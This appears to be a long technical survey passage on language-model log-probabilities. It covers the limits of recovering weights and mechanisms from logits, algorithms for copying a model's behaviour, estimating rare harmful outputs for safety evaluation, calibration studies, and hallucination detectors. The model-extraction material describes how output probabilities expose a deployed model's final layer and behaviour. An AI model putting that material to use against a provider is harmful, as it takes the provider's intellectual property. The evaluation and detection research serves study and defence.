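$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WR^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

For "The cat sat on the", the hidden state changes from (3, 1) to (4, 1), but the logits are still 4, 3, 1 and 0. The second hidden entry is 1 in both models, but it raises "mat" and "train" in the original and raises "train" and lowers "chair" in the new one. Nobody could tell from the outputs which model produced them.

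For this to work, the earlier layers must produce **Rh** instead of **h**. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* shows how to adjust their weights to do this in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Most transformers also rescale the hidden state to a standard length before the last layer, and the proof then works only for matrices that preserve length, such as rotations. That rules out the **R** in the example and roughly halves the number of unknowns, but with *d* = 4,096 about 8.4 million remain. Khilar notes that no statistic computed from the logits can distinguish the rotated models, so collecting more data would not help.

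Outside knowledge might identify the right matrix. Companies often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, and probably only one of the possible matrices fits that format. Finding it could be extremely hard, because the general version of the problem belongs to a class with no known fast method.

A rotation is a fairly harmless ambiguity, because the rotated network performs the same computation in different coordinates. Deeper in the network, the ambiguity can be more substantial. Khilar studied a toy network with a small block of 32 neurons before the last layer. The inputs to the block varied in only 8 of 64 possible directions, so the weights acting on the other 56, which were 1,792 of the 2,048 entries in the block's first weight matrix, had no effect. Khilar could also add two neurons that cancelled each other out, making the block larger without changing any outputs.

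The outputs did reveal one thing about the block, which is that information had passed through a narrow point earlier in the network. The evidence was that the hidden states spanned 40 dimensions but lay on a curved surface with only about 8, much as a circle is a one-dimensional curve but needs a two-dimensional plane to contain it. Khilar limits these results to toy models and leaves a theorem for realistic architectures as an open problem, but the examples still refute any general claim that outputs determine the internal mechanism.

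Networks that work differently can produce the same output probabilities. One network might have memorised that 12 × 12 is 144, while another multiplies the numbers, and both could give "144" a probability of 0.99. Harder multiplications might distinguish them, but only by showing that they behave differently. If they agreed on every possible prompt, their outputs couldn't show which method either one used. To test claims about mechanisms, researchers need something more than outputs, such as access to the activations or a model in which they planted the mechanism themselves.

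Output probabilities are much better suited to the more modest goal of copying a model's behaviour. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, give an algorithm that learns to imitate any model whose prompt-and-continuation matrices have approximately low rank. The algorithm needs next-token log-probabilities for prompts it chooses, and its running time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. They contrast this with learning from random samples of the model's text, which researchers widely believe is infeasible for some of these models, even at rank 2.

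The hard case is a puzzle called noisy parity. The model writes random bits, followed by a final bit that usually says whether a secret subset of them contains an odd number of ones. The subset is very hard to find from random samples alone. A user who can choose the input and see probabilities can find it by flipping one bit at a time and checking whether the probability of the final bit changes. But much of the advantage comes from choosing the input. A user who could choose it but saw only text could repeat each query and count the answers, so the example doesn't show that log-probabilities are necessary.

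The theorem also assumes that the approximation error falls quickly as the rank increases. In the open model OLMo2-1b, Golowich and colleagues found that it fell roughly as *d*^−0.1, where *d* here is the rank. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about a thousand times higher. This is slower than the theorem assumes, as they acknowledge, so the theorem does not yet guarantee that anyone can copy a commercial model this way.

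### Sampling a rare output or scoring it

Suppose a model gives a particular harmful reply to a particular prompt with a probability of one in a million. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.25 each would come to about that. An evaluator who sees only text has to keep sampling until the reply turns up. The chance that it never appears in *n* independent samples is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so seeing it at least once with 95% confidence requires:

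$$1 - (1-p)^n \ge 0.95 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)}$$

With *p* = 0.000001, *n* is about three million. Estimating the probability with a typical error of 10% takes even more samples, about 100 million, because the evaluator needs to see the reply about 100 times.

Forced scoring gives the answer in one query, as a log-probability of −13.8, the natural logarithm of one in a million. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses this shortcut to calculate how many attempts a user would need to extract a given passage of training data. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) restates the bound above with an adjustable confidence level. OpenAI's API once allowed forced scoring by returning the prompt along with its log-probabilities, but the company removed that combination in 2023.

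Output probabilities apply only to the sampling settings used to calculate them. If a service allows only the two most likely tokens at each step, "pear" can never follow "The cat sat on the", even though its raw probability is 0.013. An evaluator who scores raw probabilities has to adjust for customers' sampling settings, including the temperature.

Forced scoring also covers only the exact wording submitted. A harmful reply might have 10,000 wordings, each with a probability of one in a million, for a total of 1%. Scoring only one of them would underestimate the risk by a factor of 10,000. About 300 samples would probably be enough to find one, as long as the evaluator can recognise a harmful reply in any wording. For a broad type of behaviour, text samples can therefore be more informative than the log-probability of one wording.

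Importance sampling combines the two approaches. The evaluator draws replies from a second model that produces the harmful behaviour often, then scores each one under both models. If *q* is the second model's distribution and *P* the target's:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}[y \text{ is harmful}]\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The ratio corrects for how much more often the second model gives each reply. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work that applied this correction with a second model made by altering the target's activations, and reports large savings over ordinary sampling. Making that second model requires white-box access, but the correction requires only forced scoring. The estimate will be too low if the second model never produces some of the harmful replies the target can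 give.

All of these methods start from a prompt someone has chosen, but a company that handles a billion requests will receive some that are unlike anything its evaluators tried. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a given behaviour and track how the highest probabilities grow as they add prompts. They extrapolate that trend to forecast risks across up to 1,000 times as many queries as they tested. The forecast assumes that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, which is a poor assumption if someone is searching for a prompt that produces the behaviour.

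Searching for such prompts can fail. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) considers how often a model would produce a given output across a whole distribution of inputs. Importance sampling over inputs depends on finding some that trigger the output, and if the search finds none, the estimate will probably be zero. The paper's alternative is to fit a distribution to the model's activations or logits and use it to calculate how often the output would occur, which doesn't require an input that triggers it. The first method it develops for this uses the activations just before the final matrix, which a grey-box user doesn't see.

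An evaluator can't check every possible prompt, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. A model could give a harmful reply a probability near zero on every prompt the evaluator tries, but near one after an untested phrase.

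## Calibration experiments: do token probabilities match accuracy?

A model is calibrated if its answers with a probability of 0.7 are right 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Pretrained language models are often close to calibrated on multiple-choice questions. The later training that turns them into chat assistants usually makes them overconfident, and most people use only the assistants.

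### Measuring the error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by probability and compare each bin's average probability, conf, with its share of correct answers, acc. They then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |*B*ₘ| is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Take ten made-up answers:

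| Bin | Probabilities | Average | Correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 0.54, 0.56 | 0.55 | 2 of 2 | 0.45 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 0.72, 0.74, 0.76, 0.78 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 0.92, 0.94, 0.96, 0.98 | 0.95 | 3 of 4 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.17. Over all ten answers, the average probability is 0.79 and the accuracy is 0.8, so comparing only these averages would miss the miscalibration. However, small samples inflate the ECE. A bin of two answers can only have an accuracy of 0, 0.5 or 1, so it would show a gap even if the model's true accuracy there were 0.55.

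A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.7 has an ECE of zero, but its probabilities can't separate right answers from wrong ones. Many papers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). The model above would score 0.21, where 0 is perfect.

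Researchers also differ in which probabilities they count. Some count only the probability of the model's top option, and others count the probability of every option. If a model puts all its probability on one of four options and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is 0.30 by the first method and 0.15 by the second. For this reason, ECEs from different papers are often not comparable.

### Why pretraining rewards calibration

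Pretraining minimises cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the text that actually comes next. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of *p* on a group of two-option questions, and that answer is correct for a share *a* of them. The average loss is:

$$-a\log p - (1-a)\log(1-p)$$

Expected log loss is lowest when the model's probability for its answer, *p*, equals its accuracy, *a*. If the model is right 60% of the time, a probability of 0.9 gives an expected loss of 0.98 per question, compared with 0.67 for a probability of 0.6.

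*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends this argument to whole responses. It takes all the responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, multiplies their probabilities by a factor *s*, and rescales the probabilities of all responses so that they add up to one. As *s* moves away from 1, the loss starts to change at a rate equal to the gap between the total probability the model gives those responses and their actual share of the training text. If there is a gap, a small adjustment would lower the loss, so further training could easily improve the model. The result covers only one threshold, so it is a weaker guarantee than a low ECE, and it assumes that the network can learn the adjustment.

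Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove a more general result for answers grouped by meaning. A model is perfectly calibrated over the groups exactly when no adjustment based on the top group's probability would lower its loss. They expect, but don't prove, that real training finds all such adjustments when the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely its answer is to fall into each group.

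In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Kalai and Vempala showed that even a calibrated pretrained model must get some arbitrary facts, such as people's birthdays, wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in its training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to invent answers for at least 20% of birthdays.

Later training often optimises something other than calibration. Most of the benchmarks Kalai and colleagues examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore scores better on average than abstaining, and a model scores best by always giving its most likely answer, however doubtful. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At a threshold of 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so answering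 raises the expected score only if the model is more than 90% likely to be right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that developers damage calibration because they don't measure it.

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, should harm calibration less than some other kinds of later training because it uses the same loss as pretraining. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model to favour answers that people preferred. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B, an open model: the pretrained one, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO as well. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits their theory, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

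### Experiments from 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion weights. They labelled each possible answer with a letter and read off the probability the model assigned to each letter. The largest pretrained models were well calibrated across a wide range of subjects, including on questions designed to be misleading. Calibration improved with model size and with a few worked examples in the prompt.

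Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, because the 52-billion-parameter model was biased against choosing it. The model was much better at comparing the listed options than at recognising that they were all wrong.

"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" also tested whether models can judge their own answers. The model first wrote an answer, and a second prompt asked whether that answer was true or false. The probability of "true", called P(True), served as the confidence score. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. With 20 examples, it became reasonably well calibrated. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the same question also helped, mainly when the answers were short.

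Kadavath and colleagues ran most of these tests on pretrained models. In a brief extra experiment, they tested models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards responses that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. That temperature changes probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 for two options to 0.76 and 0.24. Users who can see the log-probabilities of all the options can make this correction themselves by dividing the log-probabilities by 2.5 and applying softmax again. The right temperature may differ for other models, so users need questions with known answers to find it. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive training might cause miscalibration that changing the temperature could not fix.

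OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's probabilities with its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, in results that Kalai and colleagues reprint. The two matched closely in the pretrained model but less closely after reinforcement learning. GPT-4 could still be well calibrated on some questions. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave its answers to US medical licensing questions an average probability of 0.96, they were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

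### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares pretrained and assistant versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Fifteen of the 18 reported accuracies are whole multiples of 1/285, which suggests five questions per subject. With 285 questions, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.7 percentage points.

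They measured confidence in four ways. The first was the probability of each option's letter. For the other three, they presented each of the four options in turn as if the model had given that answer, then measured P(True), asked for a percentage, or asked for a phrase from "very low" to "very high", which they converted into a number. The table gives the ECE for each method, with the assistants in their normal chat format.

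| Model | Pretrained, letter | Assistant, letter | Assistant, P(True) | Assistant, percentage | Assistant, phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
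| Average | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The letter probabilities became less well calibrated in all six models, although the assistants answered more questions correctly. To test whether the chat format caused this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the assistants without it. Later training alone raised the average ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the chat format added another 2.7. The small sample is unlikely to explain an increase of that size in every model.

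The letter columns shouldn't be compared with the other three. The paper says it counts all four options throughout, but its Brier score for the Gemma 3 4B assistant's letters is 0.42 at an accuracy of 58%. An average over all four options could not exceed 0.36, so the letter figures probably cover only the preferred option. Pretrained and assistant models can still be compared within the letter columns.

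Percentages and phrases score far worse than P(True), but this test is unusually hard for them. Three of every four answers the model had to judge were wrong, and many were answers it would never have chosen. A model that always claimed 100% confidence would have an ECE of 0.75, and the ECE of the percentages is close to that. In ordinary use, people ask about the answer the model gave. For that case, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), who found that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with human feedback. Dixon's clinical tests favoured token probabilities. Neither kind of confidence is reliably better, so a user should test both on questions like the ones they plan to ask.

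Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduced the overconfidence simply by presenting the same answers as the user's suggestions instead of the model's own. Average confidence fell by 16 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases. Even then, models were often inconsistent. Their confidence in four mutually exclusive options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between about 135% and 243%, depending on the method. When the answers were presented as the model's own, the totals were 198% to 315%.

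The same change lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2, a closed model, by 8 points for P(True) and 11 for phrases. Outsiders can't repeat the P(True) test on GPT-6 Astra because it returns no log-probabilities.

The largest recent study measured confidence by sampling responses instead of using token probabilities. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the confidence score. Pretrained models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Many of the assistants were poorly calibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

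Later training doesn't always make calibration worse. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that take both images and text and found that fine-tuning improved calibration on more datasets than it harmed. The models were LLaVA and Qwen-VL versions from 2023, so the result may be weak evidence about current chat assistants.

### Split wordings and misleading first tokens

A model can look miscalibrated because the researcher measured the wrong probability. If the model splits its probability among several wordings of one answer, as in Dixon's clinical example, the probability of any single wording understates how often the model gives that answer. Kadavath and colleagues used lettered options to avoid this, since each letter is a single token that stands for the whole answer.

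The answer to a free-form question can be worded in many ways, so its probability can't be read directly from one token. Nakkiran and colleagues instead estimate the total probability of a meaning by sampling, which needs only black-box access but takes a lot of compute and is imprecise. With 50 samples, the estimate of a true probability of 0.70 has a standard error of 0.065.

Lettered options cause a different problem with chat assistants, which often begin with a phrase such as "Sure". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), who found that first-token probabilities in such models don't match the answers they write. Suppose the first token is "Sure" with probability 0.90, "A" with 0.06, "B" with 0.03, and "C" or "D" with 0.005 each. A researcher who rescales the probabilities of the four letters to sum to 1 would report 60% confidence in A, even though the model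 might write "Sure, the answer is B" nearly every time.

It helps to check how much total probability the four letters have before rescaling. Here they have only 10%, which is a clear warning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues reduce the problem by starting the model's reply with "Answer:", so that a letter is the natural next token. This requires a service that accepts a partly written reply. Otherwise, the researcher can let the model answer and read the letter's probability where it appears, but that probability depends on everything the model wrote before it.

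### After a chain of thought

That dependence matters most when a model writes out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before it answers. In the earlier example, six in ten chains led to answer A, but the model gave a probability of 0.99 to whichever answer it reached. If A is correct and every question in a test is like this, running each question once would give an average confidence of 0.99, an accuracy of 0.60 and an ECE of 0.39.

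Counting answers across many chains can instead make a model appear underconfident. If the wrong answers are scattered, the most common answer can be right nearly every time even when only 60% of the chains reach it. Nakkiran and colleagues saw this when pretrained models reasoned through school maths problems. The most common answer was almost always correct but appeared in much less than 100% of the samples. Assistants that reasoned were also underconfident on the school problems, but they were overconfident on the harder maths set.

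Their theory predicts poor calibration here, because a model usually can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. To test this, they trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict this way were better calibrated.

### More precise evaluations

Token probabilities can make an evaluation more precise even if they are badly calibrated. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers multiple-choice tests in which the model's first token is its answer. If the correct letter has probability *p*, a model sampled once scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its score has an average of *p* and a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). An evaluator who records *p* itself gets the same average score without this variance. This works even if the model is overconfident, because *p*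 only has to be how often the model gives the correct answer.

The choice of questions adds variance of its own, which reading *p* can't remove. For *n* independent questions, the variance of the overall score is:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\text{Var}(p) + \mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{n}$$

In Miller's example, *p* is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Then Var(*p*) is 1/12 and the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is 1/6, so reading *p* removes two thirds of the variance. On a test of 100 questions, the standard error falls from 5.0 to 2.9 percentage points. An evaluator who sampled one answer per question would need 300 questions to match that.

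Repeated sampling gives part of the same benefit with black-box access. Two samples per question remove a third of the variance and four remove half, but no number of samples removes more than two thirds. The reduction is much smaller if most probabilities are near 0 or 1. If half the questions have *p* = 0.98 and the other half *p* = 0.02, reading *p* removes only about 8% of the variance. Later training tends to push probabilities towards these extremes, so the reduction for a chat assistant may be well below two thirds.

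The method fails if the model begins its reply with a word like "Sure" instead of the answer, if a correct answer has several wordings and the evaluator scores only one, or if the service doesn't return the correct letter's probability. It also fails when the model reasons before answering, because the probability of the correct answer then varies with the reasoning, and Miller recommends repeated sampling in that case. The lower variance that Charnock and colleagues expect from log-probabilities is therefore mostly limited to tests with short, direct answers.

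Setting the temperature to zero removes the randomness in sampling answers, but Miller advises against it because it changes what the test measures. On true-or-false questions, it turns the model's probability of answering correctly, *p*, into 1 when *p* is above 0.5 and into 0 when *p* is below 0.5. If *p* was spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the expected score rises from 67% to 75% even though the model hasn't changed.

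## Benchmark experiments: detecting wrong answers from probabilities

A badly calibrated score can still work well for detecting wrong answers. If a model gives all its right answers a probability of 0.99 and all its wrong ones 0.95, the model is far too confident in the wrong ones, but a threshold of 0.97 separates the two groups perfectly. Researchers who build detectors for false answers, often called hallucinations, therefore mostly report AUROC, which depends only on how a score ranks answers.

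Suppose two wrong answers have log-probabilities of −3 and −1, and three right ones have −2, −0.5 and −0.2. The wrong answer has the lower log-probability in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Any recalibration that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged.

Simple scores based on log-probabilities usually reach an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.8 on question-answering benchmarks. Detectors trained on labelled answers can do better, as long as the model and the questions resemble those in their training data.

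### Scoring a single answer

Write *p*ₜ for the probability of the token the model chose at position *t*, and *p*ₜ(*v*) for the probability it gave to any token *v* at that position. For an answer of *L* tokens, the four basic scores are:

$$\text{log-likelihood} = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t \qquad\qquad \text{length-normalised} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t$$

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p_t\right) \qquad\qquad \text{token entropy: } H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

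Take the question "When did the Sydney Harbour Bridge open?" and the answer "It opened in 1932.", with made-up probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log-probability | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.90 | −0.105 | The 0.10 | 0.325 |
| opened | 0.80 | −0.223 | was 0.20 | 0.500 |
| in | 0.95 | −0.051 | on 0.05 | 0.199 |
| 1932 | 0.40 | −0.916 | 1930 0.35, 1923 0.25 | 1.081 |
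| . | 0.99 | −0.010 | , 0.01 | 0.056 |

The log-likelihood is −1.31, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.27. The length-normalised score is −0.26, the perplexity is 1.30, and the average token entropy is 0.43.

Entropy measures how widely the model spread probability across possible tokens, whereas log-probability also depends on which token it picked. If it had picked "1923", the log-likelihood would have fallen to −1.78, but the entropy at that position would still be 1.08. The first three scores need only one log-probability per token, while entropy needs the whole distribution, or at least the top few alternatives.

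Averaging over tokens doesn't always help. In *Probabilities Are All You Need*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) tested several scores on five older open models, including Llama 2 and Gemma. On general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and science questions from SciQ, the log-likelihood of the model's most likely answer had an average AUROC of 0.73. The length-normalised version, which averages over tokens, had an average AUROC of 0.67 and was better in only two of the ten combinations of model and dataset. For short factual questions, an unusually long answer may be a sign of error, and dividing by length would weaken that signal.

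### Semantic entropy

A model can be sure of a fact but unsure how to phrase it. In the example above, nearly half the total entropy comes from tokens other than the year. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by measuring uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings.

The method starts by sampling several answers to the same question. A second model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same group if each one implies the other. The probability of a group *c* is the sum of the probabilities of its answers, and semantic entropy is the entropy over the groups:

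$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x)\log P(c \mid x)$$

Suppose a model answers "1932" with probability 0.4, "It opened in 1932" with 0.3, and "1930" with 0.3. Treating these as three different answers gives an entropy of:

$$-(0.4\log 0.4 + 0.3\log 0.3 + 0.3\log 0.3) = 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

(A nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural.) The first two answers mean the same thing, so their group has a probability of 0.7, and the entropy over meanings is:

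$$-(0.7\log 0.7 + 0.3\log 0.3) = 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

If "1930" were another wording of the same answer, the semantic entropy would be zero, but the entropy over wordings would still be 1.09.

Implementations differ in how they estimate this quantity. Kang and colleagues present a formula that averages −log *P*(*c*) over the groups without weighting them by probability. Their formula gives 0.78 in this example, so a threshold chosen for one version may not suit another.

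The method also works without log-probabilities. A user can sample ten answers, find that seven mean 1932 and three mean 1930, and calculate the same 0.61 from the counts. Log-probabilities make the estimate less dependent on chance when there are few samples.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that are also arbitrary. It has often done poorly in later comparisons. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, its average AUROC was 0.63, and the plain log-likelihood of the top answer beat it in all ten combinations. The comparison may be unfair, because Nguyen and colleagues generated the candidate answers with a search procedure that favours variety, so the variety among the answers reflects the procedure as well as the model's uncertainty.

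Their own method, PRO, skips the grouping and estimates the entropy over wordings from the *K* most probable answers, treating every other answer as if it were as probable as the *K*-th:

$$H \;\ge\; -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\log p_i \;-\; \Bigl(1-\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i\Bigr)\log p_K$$

No answer outside the top *K* can be more probable than the *K*-th, so the true entropy can't be lower than this estimate. With *K* = 1, the estimate is the negative log-likelihood of the top answer, or 0.92 in the example. PRO averaged 0.76 on the same tests, but Nguyen and colleagues tuned its cutoff for each model and dataset on about 100 questions with known answers. This gave it an advantage over the log-likelihood, which wasn't tuned.

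### Detectors that learn from log-probabilities

All the scores so far use a fixed rule to reduce an answer to one number. A learned detector instead takes the log-probabilities at every position and is trained on answers labelled right or wrong. Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues built an early example, LOS-Net, in 2025. It feeds the probability of each chosen token and the ranked probabilities of the alternatives into a small transformer, which outputs the probability that the answer is factual.

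Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treat the log-probabilities as a time series, like a seismograph trace. At each token, their detector receives the top 20 log-probabilities and five derived numbers:

- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
- the rank of the chosen token
- the entropy of the top 20
- the entropy of the top 20 without the chosen token
- the change since the previous token in how closely the chosen token and its strongest rival compete.

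A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes this sequence forwards and backwards. The detector then averages only the 15% of positions where the network responds most strongly, so routine tokens don't dilute a short burst of uncertainty.

The researchers trained HALT on about 60,000 labelled responses from chat, summarisation, question answering and descriptions of structured data. They then tested it on those four types of task and six others, including mathematics and programming. Their main measure was macro-F1, which accounts for both missed errors and false alarms and gives equal weight to the two classes, right answers and wrong answers. HALT scored 0.67, compared with 0.34 for perplexity and 0.43 for the best model trained on summary statistics of the sequence.

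Macro-F1 depends on the threshold, and Shapiro and colleagues used the same threshold for all ten types of task, which makes simple scores look worse than they are. On RAGTruth, a set of answers based on supplied documents, perplexity had a macro-F1 of only 0.26 but an AUROC of 0.63. The best single statistic, the entropy of the alternatives, had an AUROC of 0.66, while HALT, the trained network, reached 0.71. HALT's advantage is therefore real but much smaller than the F1 scores suggest.

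A detector could learn that some kinds of text are often wrong, without using the probabilities. In a more convincing comparison, Shapiro and colleagues checked for this by training a text classifier on the same responses. It scored 0.62 overall, and HALT beat it on all ten types of task, by up to 34 points on mathematical, logical and other tasks outside the training set. The log-probabilities therefore carried information that this classifier couldn't get from the wording. Shapiro and colleagues didn't compare HALT with a leading chat model as the judge, which might read the text much better.

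They also varied how many log-probabilities HALT received per token. The macro-F1 was 0.59 with one, 0.64 with five, 0.66 with ten and 0.67 with 20. A user whose service returns only the chosen token's log-probability would still get much of the benefit.

In most of these tests, Shapiro and colleagues used forced scoring, running responses from various models through Llama 3.1 8B to get log-probabilities. The score therefore measures how probable another model's text is under Llama, which isn't quite the same as a model's confidence in its own text. On Llama's own answers, HALT's AUROC ranged from 0.59 on news summaries to 0.90 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with 20 further samples, scored 0.68 and 0.65 on the same two tasks. The SelfCheckGPT figures come from a different paper, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

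### Adding the identity of the alternatives

A list of probabilities doesn't show which words the model was choosing between. A model that splits its probability between "big" and "small" may be about to make a mistake, while a split between "big" and "huge" affects only the wording. If the probabilities are the same, any detector that uses only those numbers must give both cases the same score.

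*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents GURI, a detector that uses the tokens themselves as well as their probabilities. GURI gives every token a fixed code made from random vectors and combines it with the token's log-probability. The rest of the detector follows LOS-Net. Because the codes depend only on a token's text, the same detector can process output from models with different vocabularies.

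The experiments tested GURI on Gemma 4 12B, Llama 3.2 3B and Ministral 3 8B, using the ten most likely tokens at each position. Each dataset provided about 10,000 answers for training and validation and another 10,000 for testing. The baselines were LOS-Net and the best of six simple scores, such as the average or lowest token probability. The open-model columns below show the average AUROC across the three models.

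| Questions | Simple score, open models | LOS-Net, open models | GURI, open models | LOS-Net, GPT-4.1 | GURI, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (combining several facts) | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Natural Questions, with a source text | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

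Even at GURI's average AUROC, a user could get many false alarms. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a user who wants to catch 80% of the wrong answers would also flag 69% of the right ones at an AUROC of 0.60, 51% at 0.72 and 38% at 0.79.

The results don't fully support the explanation about synonyms. With random codes, "huge" is no closer to "big" than "small" is, so the detector has to learn from labelled examples which tokens indicate a wrong answer. Codes from a trained language model, which do place similar words together, did slightly worse than random codes. GURI could instead be learning which topics the model gets wrong, since the alternatives reveal the topic. When Goldshtein and colleagues gave the detector only the identities of the tokens the model didn't choose, it did as well as the full version. The chosen tokens alone gave a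 smaller improvement. The rejected alternatives therefore matter, but they could help by revealing either rival facts or the topic. A text classifier trained on the same answers, like the one in the HALT experiments, would help to separate these explanations.

The labels are another weakness. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer anywhere, and a refusal usually counted as wrong. Refusals tend to use the same few words, so a detector that takes tokens as input may identify them easily. The open models also had to generate 100 tokens even if they finished answering sooner, and a match in the extra text counted too.

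The GPT-4.1 test is closer to normal use. The researchers got the top ten log-probabilities through OpenAI's API, whereas for the open models they standardised the inputs with statistics from the full vocabulary. The improvement from token identities was smaller on GPT-4.1 and disappeared on TriviaQA.

### Changing the model or the questions

Trained detectors often lose much of their accuracy when the model changes. When Shapiro and colleagues applied a HALT detector trained on Llama 3.1 8B to log-probabilities from Qwen 2.5 7B, its macro-F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.54. The macro-F1 of a detector trained on Qwen and applied to Llama fell from 0.63 to 0.51, barely above the 0.507 expected from random guessing in proportion to the classes. The models differ in their typical entropy and in how their uncertainty changes around a mistake.

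Retraining the detector for each model solves this. Detectors trained the same way reached macro-F1 scores between 0.59 and 0.67 on eight models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters. Training takes minutes on one graphics processor, but it also requires labelled answers. A developer can reuse the same labelled answers for every new model if forced scoring is available, but otherwise someone has to collect and label new ones each time the model changes.

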